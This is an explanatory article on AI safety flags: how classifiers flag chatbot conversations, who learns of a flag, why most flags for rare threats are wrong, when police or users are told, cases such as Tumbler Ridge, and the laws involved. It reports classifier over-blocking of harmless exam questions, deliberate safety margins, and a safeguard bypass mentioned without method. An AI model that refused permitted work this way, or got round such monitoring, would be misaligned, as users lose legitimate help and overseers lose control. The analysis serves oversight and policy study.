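# Who should be told when an AI interaction is flagged by a safety system

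## What a flag is and who can see it

Companies that run AI chatbots automatically check what people type and what the models write back. A flag marks an exchange that, according to one of these checks, may be harmful or break the company's rules. Someone then has to decide who should be told: the user, the business whose app carried the message, the company that runs the model, a regulator, the police, or perhaps a parent.

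Most flags come from a safety classifier, a program that scores a prompt or an answer for a category of harm and triggers a flag above a set score. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the documentation for Amazon's service for renting out AI models, defines a classifier as an algorithm that assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence to a model's inputs and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are versions of its Claude models that it has prompted or specially trained for this task, and it can run several on one conversation, each for a different harm. Flags also come from people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, takes user reports alongside its automated checks, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

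A flag is a suspicion, and sometimes a weak one. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. The cause may also lie outside the message. OpenAI warned in June 2026 that a run of risky-looking biology or cybersecurity requests could lead to extra checks on everything an account sends, whatever the subject. According to *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, OpenAI also pauses conversations with its Astra models when the AI agent may have misread its instructions, for instance before a destructive change to someone's files. Such a flag casts no suspicion on the user. Anthropic acknowledges in *Our Approach to User Safety* that some flags are false positives, meaning that the flagged interaction was harmless.

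### The parties

The end user is the person who types to the AI system. The model provider is the company that runs the underlying model and, usually, its safety classifiers. In ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude app, end users deal with the provider directly. But much AI use goes through a deploying developer, a company or person who builds an app on someone else's model and offers it to end users. The developer may rent the model directly from the provider or from a cloud host such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which runs it on its own computers.

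Regulators and police have no routine access to flags. They learn of one when a company reports it or answers a legal demand.

### A request through the company's own app

Suppose a student using Anthropic's app asks Claude Fable, the company's most capable generally available line of models, how a certain toxin stops a nerve from firing. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company runs classifiers on every request to these models. The biology classifiers flag a large fraction of the questions Anthropic considers dual-use, including those about toxicology, so an innocent question may well be flagged. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats, so a block can come from text the student never typed.

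If the classifier flags her question, the app reruns it on a less capable model, Claude Opus, as a fallback. She sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. If she has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and she can reword the question or send it to the weaker model herself. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning, with no fallback.

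OpenAI more often delays the answer while another automated check runs, then releases or withholds it. Its messages to users have become less informative. Some older app versions display a message saying that the user's conversations have "multiple flags for possible biological safety risk", which reveals both the subject and that there was more than one flag. In newer messages, OpenAI mentions only additional safety checks or content that it can't show.

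In other cases the user may notice nothing. Anthropic can steer a response by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text the model receives with the user's message, and does not say that it tells the user. Fallbacks can also be silent. In early 2026 OpenAI began sending suspicious requests in Codex, its coding agent, to an older model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only the latest test version of one Codex program displayed a message about this at the time, and the other versions were due to follow within days.

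A flag also affects how long Anthropic keeps data. When a consumer deletes an ordinary chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage systems within 30 days. If its systems have flagged the chat as a violation, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The scores can therefore remain for five years after the text is deleted, when nobody could check whether they were fair.

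Next, a person may read the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI does not mention telling the user when a reviewer reads a conversation and dismisses the flag.

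By default, the flag stays inside the company, except for what the user can infer from the answer she got. OpenAI says most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between it and the user. It notifies police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's cannot read the chats, but OpenAI may alert them in rare cases of possible acute distress. The owner of a company workspace can receive alerts about the Astra pauses, but only after setting up a feed for them.

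### The same request through another company's app

Suppose the student instead asks her question through a study app that a small firm has built on the same model. Her message goes to the firm's server, which sends it to the model provider through an API, a channel that lets one company's software call another's. The provider sees a request from the firm's account and cannot tell the student from the app's other users unless the firm attaches an identifier for her. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* leaves that choice to the developer. Anthropic asks only that any identifier be a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code used in place of her name.

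The classifier runs as before, but the result goes to the firm's software. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a set-up in which the developer receives a refusal that usually names a policy area, and the request falls back to another model only if the developer has configured that. The developer then decides what the student sees, which could be an honest explanation, a vague error or an answer from another model with no comment. The student may well be the only party who doesn't know about the flag.

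Warnings also go to the account holder. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails the organisation a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* likewise ties warnings to violations across a developer's entire API account. Misuse by a few people can therefore cause everyone else to lose access to the app.

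User identifiers can reduce the number of people a block affects, but they can leave the blocked individual worse off. In high-confidence cases, currently those involving risky biology or chemistry, OpenAI can use an identifier to block a single end user, and it says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. Under the cybersecurity rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, by contrast, the loss of access is temporary, and OpenAI limits it to one user, after human review and warnings, if the developer supplies identifiers. In either case, the student depends on the developer to tell her what happened.

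Storage varies more here, because many business customers have negotiated "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps none of their content. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Google keeps Gemini API traffic for 55 days, and its *Abuse monitoring* says authorised employees may "confirm or correct" a flag. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' storage for its most capable models, even for most customers that had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text, but a flag is one of the things that can give a small group of approved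 reviewers access. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had tested another approach, in which it receives a narrow safety signal while the customer keeps zero retention. This is better for privacy, but it limits what anyone can later disclose, because a company that has the signal but not the text can say that something looked wrong but can't show what it was. OpenAI already tells some users with zero retention that it cannot explain in detail why it ended a chat.

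When another company hosts a model on its cloud, the model's developer may never see the flagged text. As recently as April 2026, AWS promised no human review and no storage. According to a later version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, though some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. Amazon staff may review what the classifiers flag, but Amazon does not share the stored text with Anthropic. Similarly, OpenAI does not see prompts to those of its models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft reviews suspicious samples with AI models first and with its own employees where necessary.

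Google Cloud, by contrast, requires customers using Claude Fable 5 to agree to share the retained data with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's guidance, the data stays in Google's cloud. These can both be true if Anthropic examines the data there, though neither company says so explicitly. So different companies' staff may see the same student's question to the same model, depending on which cloud provider the developer uses.

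### What can follow a flag, and what there is to tell

Companies can respond to a flag in several ways, some of which stay hidden unless someone discloses them.

| Response | What the company does | Who notices without a separate notice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Withholds the answer, or stops it partway | The end user in the company's own app; the developer in a third-party app |
| Fallback | Answers with a different, usually less capable, model | Possibly nobody, unless the answer carries a label |
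| Warning | Tells the account holder that their use seems to break the rules | The account holder, who in a third-party app is the developer |
| Suspension | Cuts off access for a time or until a review | The account holder, and every end user if a whole app loses access |
| Ban | Closes the account, and sometimes the person's other accounts | The account holder, at the next attempt to log in |
| Human review | Has a staff member read the exchange and its context | Nobody outside the company |
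| Referral | Reports the user to the police or another authority without an order to do so | The authority |

Anthropic says it may also take a milder measure, temporarily making its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules. In the table, a measure's visibility to the user does not depend on its seriousness. A user sees at once that a homework question has been refused, but could find no trace of a stranger reading the conversation or of a report to the police.

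Telling someone about a flag can mean disclosing any of at least five facts. The first is that a flag occurred, and the second is its category, such as biology or cybersecurity. The third is the evidence, meaning the words, file or pattern of use that triggered the flag, which matters a good deal when the text came from a web page. The fourth is the consequence, such as a weaker model or a closed account. The fifth is that someone else knows, such as a parent, the police or a reviewer at a cloud host. A company can disclose any of these and withhold the rest. Anthropic's fallback label shows the consequence but not the evidence. When OpenAI alerts a parent, it shares only what the parent needs to support the teenager's safety. OpenAI commits to very little when it comes to explaining enforcement to users, saying that it "may notify you with details and reasons" afterward.

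Fairness, security and legal duties can conflict when a company decides whom to tell about a flag. Telling the flagged person is fairer, because she cannot contest a decision she doesn't know about. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The bans cover more than flagged conversations, so these figures don't measure how accurate flags are, but a little over one appeal in ten succeeded, and users can only appeal bans they know about. Telling the user can also weaken security, because details that help an honest user correct a mistake also help an attacker learn what triggers a flag. Anthropic charges for some refused requests so that large-scale attacks on its safeguards cost money. Legal duties can override both concerns. The EU's Digital Services Act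 requires Anthropic to publish reports on its moderation of certain Claude features, and US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, to which Anthropic sent 15,079 child safety reports in the same half-year. Other laws, such as money-laundering rules for banks, forbid a company to tell a suspect about a report.

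## How far a flag can be trusted

Before a company decides whom to tell about a flag, it needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. That likelihood is often much lower than the classifier's accuracy suggests, because if a threat is rare enough, even a very accurate classifier will be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### Why most flags for rare threats are wrong

A hypothetical chatbot service has 10 million conversations a day, and in 10 of them the user is seriously planning to attack someone. The service's classifier catches 90% of these threats and wrongly flags 0.01% of all other conversations. On a typical day it flags 9 real threats and about 1,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

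The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that a classifier flags, here 0.01%. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, here 99%. If the service reported every flagged user to the police, it could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 0.01% and still be wrong about 99% of the people it reported.

Now suppose human reviewers read every flagged conversation. They pass on 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones.

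| Stage | Real threats | Harmless conversations | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| After the classifier | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After human review | 8.1 | about 20 | 29% |

A flag from the classifier is strong evidence, because it is 9,000 times as likely on a real threat as on a harmless conversation (90% divided by 0.01%). But the odds of a real threat start at one to a million, so a flag raises them to only 9 to 1,000. The reviewers multiply the odds by another 45 (90% divided by 2%), to about 405 to 1,000, or a 29% chance. They also dismiss some real threats, and they can't recover the one that the classifier missed.

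The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the threat is. If there were 1,000 real threats a day instead of 10, about 47% of the same classifier's unreviewed flags would be correct. A flag for a common kind of misuse therefore deserves more trust than a flag for a planned shooting, even if both classifiers are equally accurate.

A false-positive rate of 0.01% is also optimistic. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested an experimental classifier, HERALD, on harmless prompts from seven standard test sets. HERALD wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 1.4% of them on average, depending on which language model it was monitoring. That is a good result for a research classifier, but at 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 1.4% would produce 140,000 false flags. Reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 11,000 hours of work a day. The rate also varied by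 test set. HERALD made no mistakes on code and school mathematics, but with one model it wrongly flagged 6.1% of a set of general instructions.

Measured error rates depend heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested classifiers meant to stop AI agents from acting on harmful requests. At first the harmless requests were unrelated to the harmful topics, and even a simple classifier that looked at short strings of letters could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly. The researchers then had an AI model write 296 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, with aims such as education or fact-checking. A classifier that had not seen such requests in training flagged 91–100% of them. After retraining on them, the classifiers caught at least 98.4% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones. Teachers, journalists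 and novelists often write about dangerous topics, so a classifier with a low average error rate may still wrongly flag many of their requests.

### When to tell an outsider

Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *B* the benefit of telling someone when it is right, and *H* the harm of telling them when it is wrong. Telling has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. It is worth doing when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to:

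*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Only the ratio of *H* to *B* matters, so the company doesn't need to put a price on either.

If a flag reported to the police is wrong, officers, possibly armed, may turn up at the home of someone who was writing a horror story. If it is right, the report may prevent an attack. But *B* is less than the full value of preventing one, because the police may be unable to act on a chat log, or may act and fail. If *B* is still three times *H* after allowing for this, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. An unreviewed flag from the invented service, at 0.9%, falls far short, while a reviewed one, at 29%, just passes. If *B* were only twice *H*, the threshold would be 33% and the reviewed flag would fail too, so reasonable people could disagree about the same case.

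Preventing a murder may be worth far more than three mistaken visits. If it is worth more than 111, the rule favours reporting even the unreviewed flags. But the police would then get about a thousand reports a day from one company, only nine of them right, and could hardly investigate them all properly. Each false report makes the true ones less useful, so *B* falls as the number of reports rises. Hanson raises a similar worry about US state laws on suicide risk in chatbots, many of which require operators to report how often they refer users to help. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, she writes that too many false reports could overwhelm the reporting systems.

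A mistaken private note to the developer whose app carried the request takes a few minutes of the developer's time and slightly reduces the user's privacy. A correct note lets the developer check records that the model provider lacks and stop the misuse. If that benefit (*B*) is 50 times the harm of a mistaken note (*H*), the note is justified when the flag has more than about a 2% chance of being right. The reviewed flag is well above that threshold. The unreviewed flag is still below it in this example, but would exceed it if the threat were more common.

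This low threshold makes sense only if the developer treats the note as a suspicion. If the developer's software closes the user's account whenever a note arrives, *H* becomes the harm of a wrongful ban. If that harm is ten times the earlier *H*, the threshold rises to about 17%. A provider can keep *H* low by stating that nobody has reviewed the flag and that most flags of its kind are false.

The company should also use the value of *p* for the specific case, since 29% is only an average. A message that names a victim and a date deserves more weight than a vague one. Repeated flags may deserve less weight than they seem to, because a single request can cause several of them. Anthropic warns that a user who returns to a Fable model after a fallback may trigger the safeguards again, because the original request is still in the conversation.

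### Why notice to the user follows a different rule

Unlike the police or a developer, the user usually knows whether the suspicion is true. Notifying the user is most useful when the flag is wrong, because it helps an innocent user clear up the mistake but mainly warns a guilty one to be careful.

Let *V* be the value of notice to an innocent user and *C* the cost of alerting a guilty one. Telling the user is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pC*, or:

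*p* < *V* / (*V* + *C*)

The inequality is now reversed, so the weaker the flag, the stronger the case for telling the user. For the invented service's unreviewed flags, silence would be better only if alerting a guilty user did more than 111 times as much harm as notifying an innocent user did good. After human review, that threshold falls to about 2.5 times.

*C* depends on how much the notice reveals, and could be very large if the user is trying to make a biological weapon. It could also be negative, because a warning may put off someone who was only half serious, and a person in distress may accept an offer of help. But a company can't justify keeping a flag from the user by arguing that the flag is too uncertain, although that uncertainty is a reason not to tell the police.

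### What companies publish about their errors

Both rules require a value for *p*, the share of flags that are right, but most of the figures companies published in 2026 measure something else.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so it gives only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. Even when the trigger rate is low, nearly all flags can be wrong. If one session in 10,000 were harmful and the classifiers caught every one, a trigger rate of 5% would mean that only one in 500 flagged sessions was harmful.

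Other figures are shares of traffic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that its safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An AI developer in one of those organisations could encounter these safeguards constantly. OpenAI gave no number for Codex in early 2026, saying only that it expected to reroute "a very small portion of traffic".

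In outside tests, safety flags fell much more heavily on some subjects than on others. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous tester put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5 soon after its launch. The classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but 11 of the 15 on virology and all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The sample is small, but a larger test found a similar pattern. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused, then rescored the results with those refusals counted as failures. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on a set of graduate-level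 science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which implies that the safeguards blocked at least 37% of those questions.

Anthropic has since narrowed its classifiers. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. In September the company said that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). These are large improvements, but a user can't tell from either figure how likely a remaining flag is to be right.

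The closest thing to a real false-positive measurement is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which counts harmless sessions that the safeguards would wrongly block. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Claude Opus 5's. The measurement is limited because the AI grader judged the sessions from their content and could not check who the users were.

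In the system card, Anthropic also defines a false positive more narrowly than a user would, as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, a classifier that stops an honest vaccine researcher's dual-use question about a virus has worked as intended. But the researcher is harmless, and anyone who treated the flag as evidence against her would be mistaken. This definition may partly explain why Anthropic can report "low volumes of false positives" for biology, one of the categories in which it charges for refused requests. On its help page, Anthropic claims instead that these categories have the lowest false-positive *rates*. That is a different claim, because a low volume could just mean that few people ask harmless questions of that kind.

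### Flags that are wrong by design

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin means the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests.

The threshold rule supports blocking a request even when *p* is tiny, because a mistaken fallback gives the user a somewhat worse answer, while a correct one might help prevent a cyberattack. But the threshold for a police report is far higher, so a company that blocks at a tiny *p* can't use the same flag as grounds for a report and needs a separate, stricter test.

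The meaning of a flag can also change when the classifier is updated. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but flags routine coding and debugging more often. A programmer flagged by the new classifier in July probably would not have been flagged for the same work in early June. Anyone who reads an old flag needs to know which version of the classifier produced it.

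### What human reviewers add and where they fail

The second check can also be automated. For cybersecurity on Fable 5.1, Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, and passes what the probe flags to a separate AI model that helps decide whether to block. This takes little enough compute to run on all traffic. But a second check adds information only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first, and the same phrase may mislead two automated systems.

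People can bring judgement that a classifier lacks. OpenAI says its reviewers matter because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing "intent or nuance". A reviewer who reads the earlier messages may find that a threat belongs to a character in a short story, or that the user wants to kill an opponent in a video game. Context can also make a case look worse, because a message that seems harmless alone may fit a pattern built up over weeks. OpenAI consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. It keeps its criteria for police referral flexible because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, the means or the time. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes it harder to ensure that two reviewers would treat the same user alike.

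The missing context is often outside the conversation. A security consultant testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into it may type the same requests. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The reviewer can see that a user claims to have permission, but a criminal would claim it too. Checking the user's identity and employer would help more than rereading the transcript, and companies now offer wider access to security professionals who agree to such checks.

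Fiction causes similar trouble, because a novelist may ask for a convincing murder plot, and so may someone who is planning a murder and claims to be writing a novel. Jokes are hard to judge because they depend on tone and on knowing the person, and the reviewer has only text from a stranger. Passing remarks about death are also hard, because Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate way to predict suicidal intent outside clinical settings. She describes a test in which a user wrote of wondering about death lately, "but not how or when it would happen". The chatbot took this for a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. A classifier that made the same mistake would not flag the conversation, so no reviewer would see it.

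Reviewers may also not know whose words they are reading. A family may share one account, and a teenager's jokes about school can look sinister next to a parent's questions about hunting rifles. An account's history makes human review useful, but it can also make several innocent people look like one suspicious person. The problem is greater with apps that send the provider no user identifiers. OpenAI said in early 2026 that it planned to move most of Codex's cybersecurity checks from accounts to individual requests. Checking individual requests protects people who share an account with a suspect, but makes it harder to notice an attack spread over many requests.

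The reviewers in the invented example are probably too accurate. The classifier has already removed the easy cases, so the harmless conversations that reach reviewers are the ones that look most like threats. If reviewers passed on 10% of the false flags instead of 2%, only about 7% of the cases they approved would be real. OpenAI's account of its review process gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real threat may also come to expect false alarms. Even a reviewer who takes a case seriously may decide it falls short of the threshold for a report, as OpenAI's staff did in 2025 with the account of the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

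## Alerting police, parents and others outside the service

When a flag suggests that a user may soon kill or injure someone, a company that is going to call the police should usually do so the same day, though it can wait until the next week to explain a ban to the user. In the best-known case so far, the company decided not to call the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

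OpenAI's vice-president of global policy later explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral to the police. She did not mention the disagreement among staff that the Wall Street Journal had uncovered.

On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed an education assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the local secondary school, before killing herself. The attack injured another 27 people. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for detecting banned users who return had missed her.

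OpenAI may well have been right in June 2025 that no attack was imminent, since the attack came eight months later. But imminence is a better guide to how fast the police should act than to whether they should be told about someone. If anything, a person still months away from an attack is easier to stop. Banning the user's account didn't help much, because she could open another, and it let her know that OpenAI had noticed her.

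Nobody can say whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Officers might have visited, talked to a teenager about some violent stories and left without taking further action. The conversations are not public, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said he had avoided asking what was in them so as not to compromise the police investigation.

O'Leary wrote her letter two days after a meeting with four Canadian ministers. She said that OpenAI no longer expected a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it referred an account to police, and that under the new criteria it would have referred the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

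O'Leary dates OpenAI's work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", so it began before the shooting. If the new criteria were also in force by then, OpenAI had already banned an account that met them, and O'Leary doesn't mention anyone rechecking old cases. That would have taken fairly little work, because only cases that reviewers had already considered sending to the police needed checking. A company that loosens its criteria should apply them to cases it recently decided not to report.

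OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Solomon said the company's commitments "do not go far enough". They are also voluntary, so OpenAI can reverse them at any time.

Victims have also sued OpenAI. In March the mother of a badly wounded 12-year-old filed suit in British Columbia, alleging that ChatGPT had given the shooter guidance on weapons and on earlier attacks. Seven families sued in federal court in California, and *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported another 30 suits there in September, from staff and students at the school. The new plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Eby blamed these suits on OpenAI's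 decision to walk away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month the province sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The central legal question is whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning.

### What happened when companies did call

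In August 2026 a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and called the San Francisco police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the man told a local news site he had been joking. By 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

The man wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, a long delay if the company thought the threat was urgent. Anthropic told the police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but did not give them the transcripts, according to Common Dreams. Withholding the transcripts gave the man some privacy, but it left the police relying on a summary from the company he had supposedly threatened. A company can hardly be impartial about threats to its own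 staff, so the police especially need to see the user's actual words in these cases. Anthropic did have reason to be nervous, since days after the messages, security guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed.

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The following night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, and its reviewers read them and reported her. Deputies arrested her at home. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she now faces a felony charge under a Florida law against written or electronic threats, and that the sheriff said she used AI like a "diary".

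That remark could matter in court because the Florida law applies to threats sent in a way that allows another person to see them. A diary normally has no other reader, but Anthropic's staff can read a flagged chat. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the company's monitoring turns a private outburst into a criminal threat.

French prosecutors took a narrower view in a similar case. A 37-year-old man in Strasbourg had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News reports that the FBI alerted the French authorities through Pharos, France's portal for reporting illegal content online, and that the RAID, a police tactical unit, arrested him on 3 April 2026. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and after his release the authorities had him hospitalised against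 his will. It is hard to say whether the flag was right, because he apparently had no means to kill anyone but may well have needed help. Arrest by a tactical unit was a harsh way to get him that help.

According to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026), Anthropic gave the FBI the messages and data of a man in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters in a conversation with Claude. Korean police visited him but found no dangerous materials.

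None of these accounts describes an attack in preparation. The reports may still have been justified, because a police visit may deter an attack, and a prevented attack looks the same as a false alarm. These are only the cases that reached the press, and OpenAI declined to say how many users it had reported, according to Waldvogel and De Vynck in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*.

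### What the law permits and requires

Companies have much more discretion over threats of violence than over child abuse images, at least in the United States.

| Rule | Trigger | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency disclosure (18 USC 2702) | A good-faith belief that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | Nothing, but it may tell a US government body |
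| US child abuse reporting (18 USC 2258A) | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking or enticement of a child | Report to the national clearing house |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | A suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Promptly inform the police or judicial authorities |
| Canada's Bill C-34, section 51 (not yet law) | A user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone | Interrupt the chat and direct the user to a crisis service |
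| Canada's Bill C-34, section 58 (not yet law) | The company operates a regulated chatbot | Disclose its criteria for notifying police, and how often it does so |

US federal law generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing their contents, except in emergencies. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that this decades-old framework was built for email and messaging. The emergency exception's threshold is lower than the one OpenAI applied in 2025. In 2002 Congress removed the requirement that the danger be "immediate", but the emergency must still call for disclosure without delay.

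The exception covers disclosure only to US government bodies, not to foreign police, a school or the person under threat. This may be why the warnings about the men in France and South Korea went through the FBI. It is unclear whether the statute restricts chatbot companies at all. An email provider carries a message to someone else, but a chatbot company is arguably the recipient of a user's messages, and the statute lets a recipient consent to disclosure.

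A very large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report child abuse material can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. The law does not require companies to search for the material, partly because of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If the law forced a company to search, a court might treat the company as an agent of the police and exclude the evidence it found.

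A strict duty to report suits abuse images better than threats, because the image is evidence of a crime, while a threat needs interpretation. Reports of images can still be mistaken. In 2022 the New York Times described a San Francisco father whom Google had reported for photographs of his toddler's groin, which he had taken for a doctor to review. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

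**European Union.** Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires companies to alert the authorities on only a suspicion that a crime threatening life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. If the Tumbler Ridge user had lived in France, the concerns of OpenAI's reviewers might have been enough to trigger this duty. But the article applies to "hosting services", which store information at a user's request. A saved chat history arguably fits that description, though it is unsettled how far the term covers chatbots. The Act also doesn't let governments impose a general duty to monitor users.

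The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced in June 2026, would not have obliged OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter, although the bill's minister has cited the case in support of it. Under Section 17, a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would have to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the federal police. The threshold is "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, with no mention of imminence.

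When a user expresses one of the intentions in the table, section 51 requires the chatbot to break off immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available to respond at that moment. Read literally, this would apply to a teenager who threatens to strangle his brother over a video game. That is tolerable, because a false alarm only gives him a phone number he doesn't need. But the provision could do harm if someone in real despair takes the interruption as a brush-off.

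Under section 58, a company must give the Commission its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, and report the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances. The published version must leave out the circumstances. A company without criteria could comply by saying so, but it would have to publish that answer. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) warns that plaintiffs could use these plans to build class actions.

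On 5 December 2026 the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, but DLA Piper expects it could take years for every provision to come into force, because regulations must first settle details such as which chatbots are large enough to be covered.

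American states have so far moved toward section 51. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require companies offering companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to have a protocol for directing suicidal users to crisis services. Neither law requires the companies to call the police or warn an intended victim.

### The comparison with therapists

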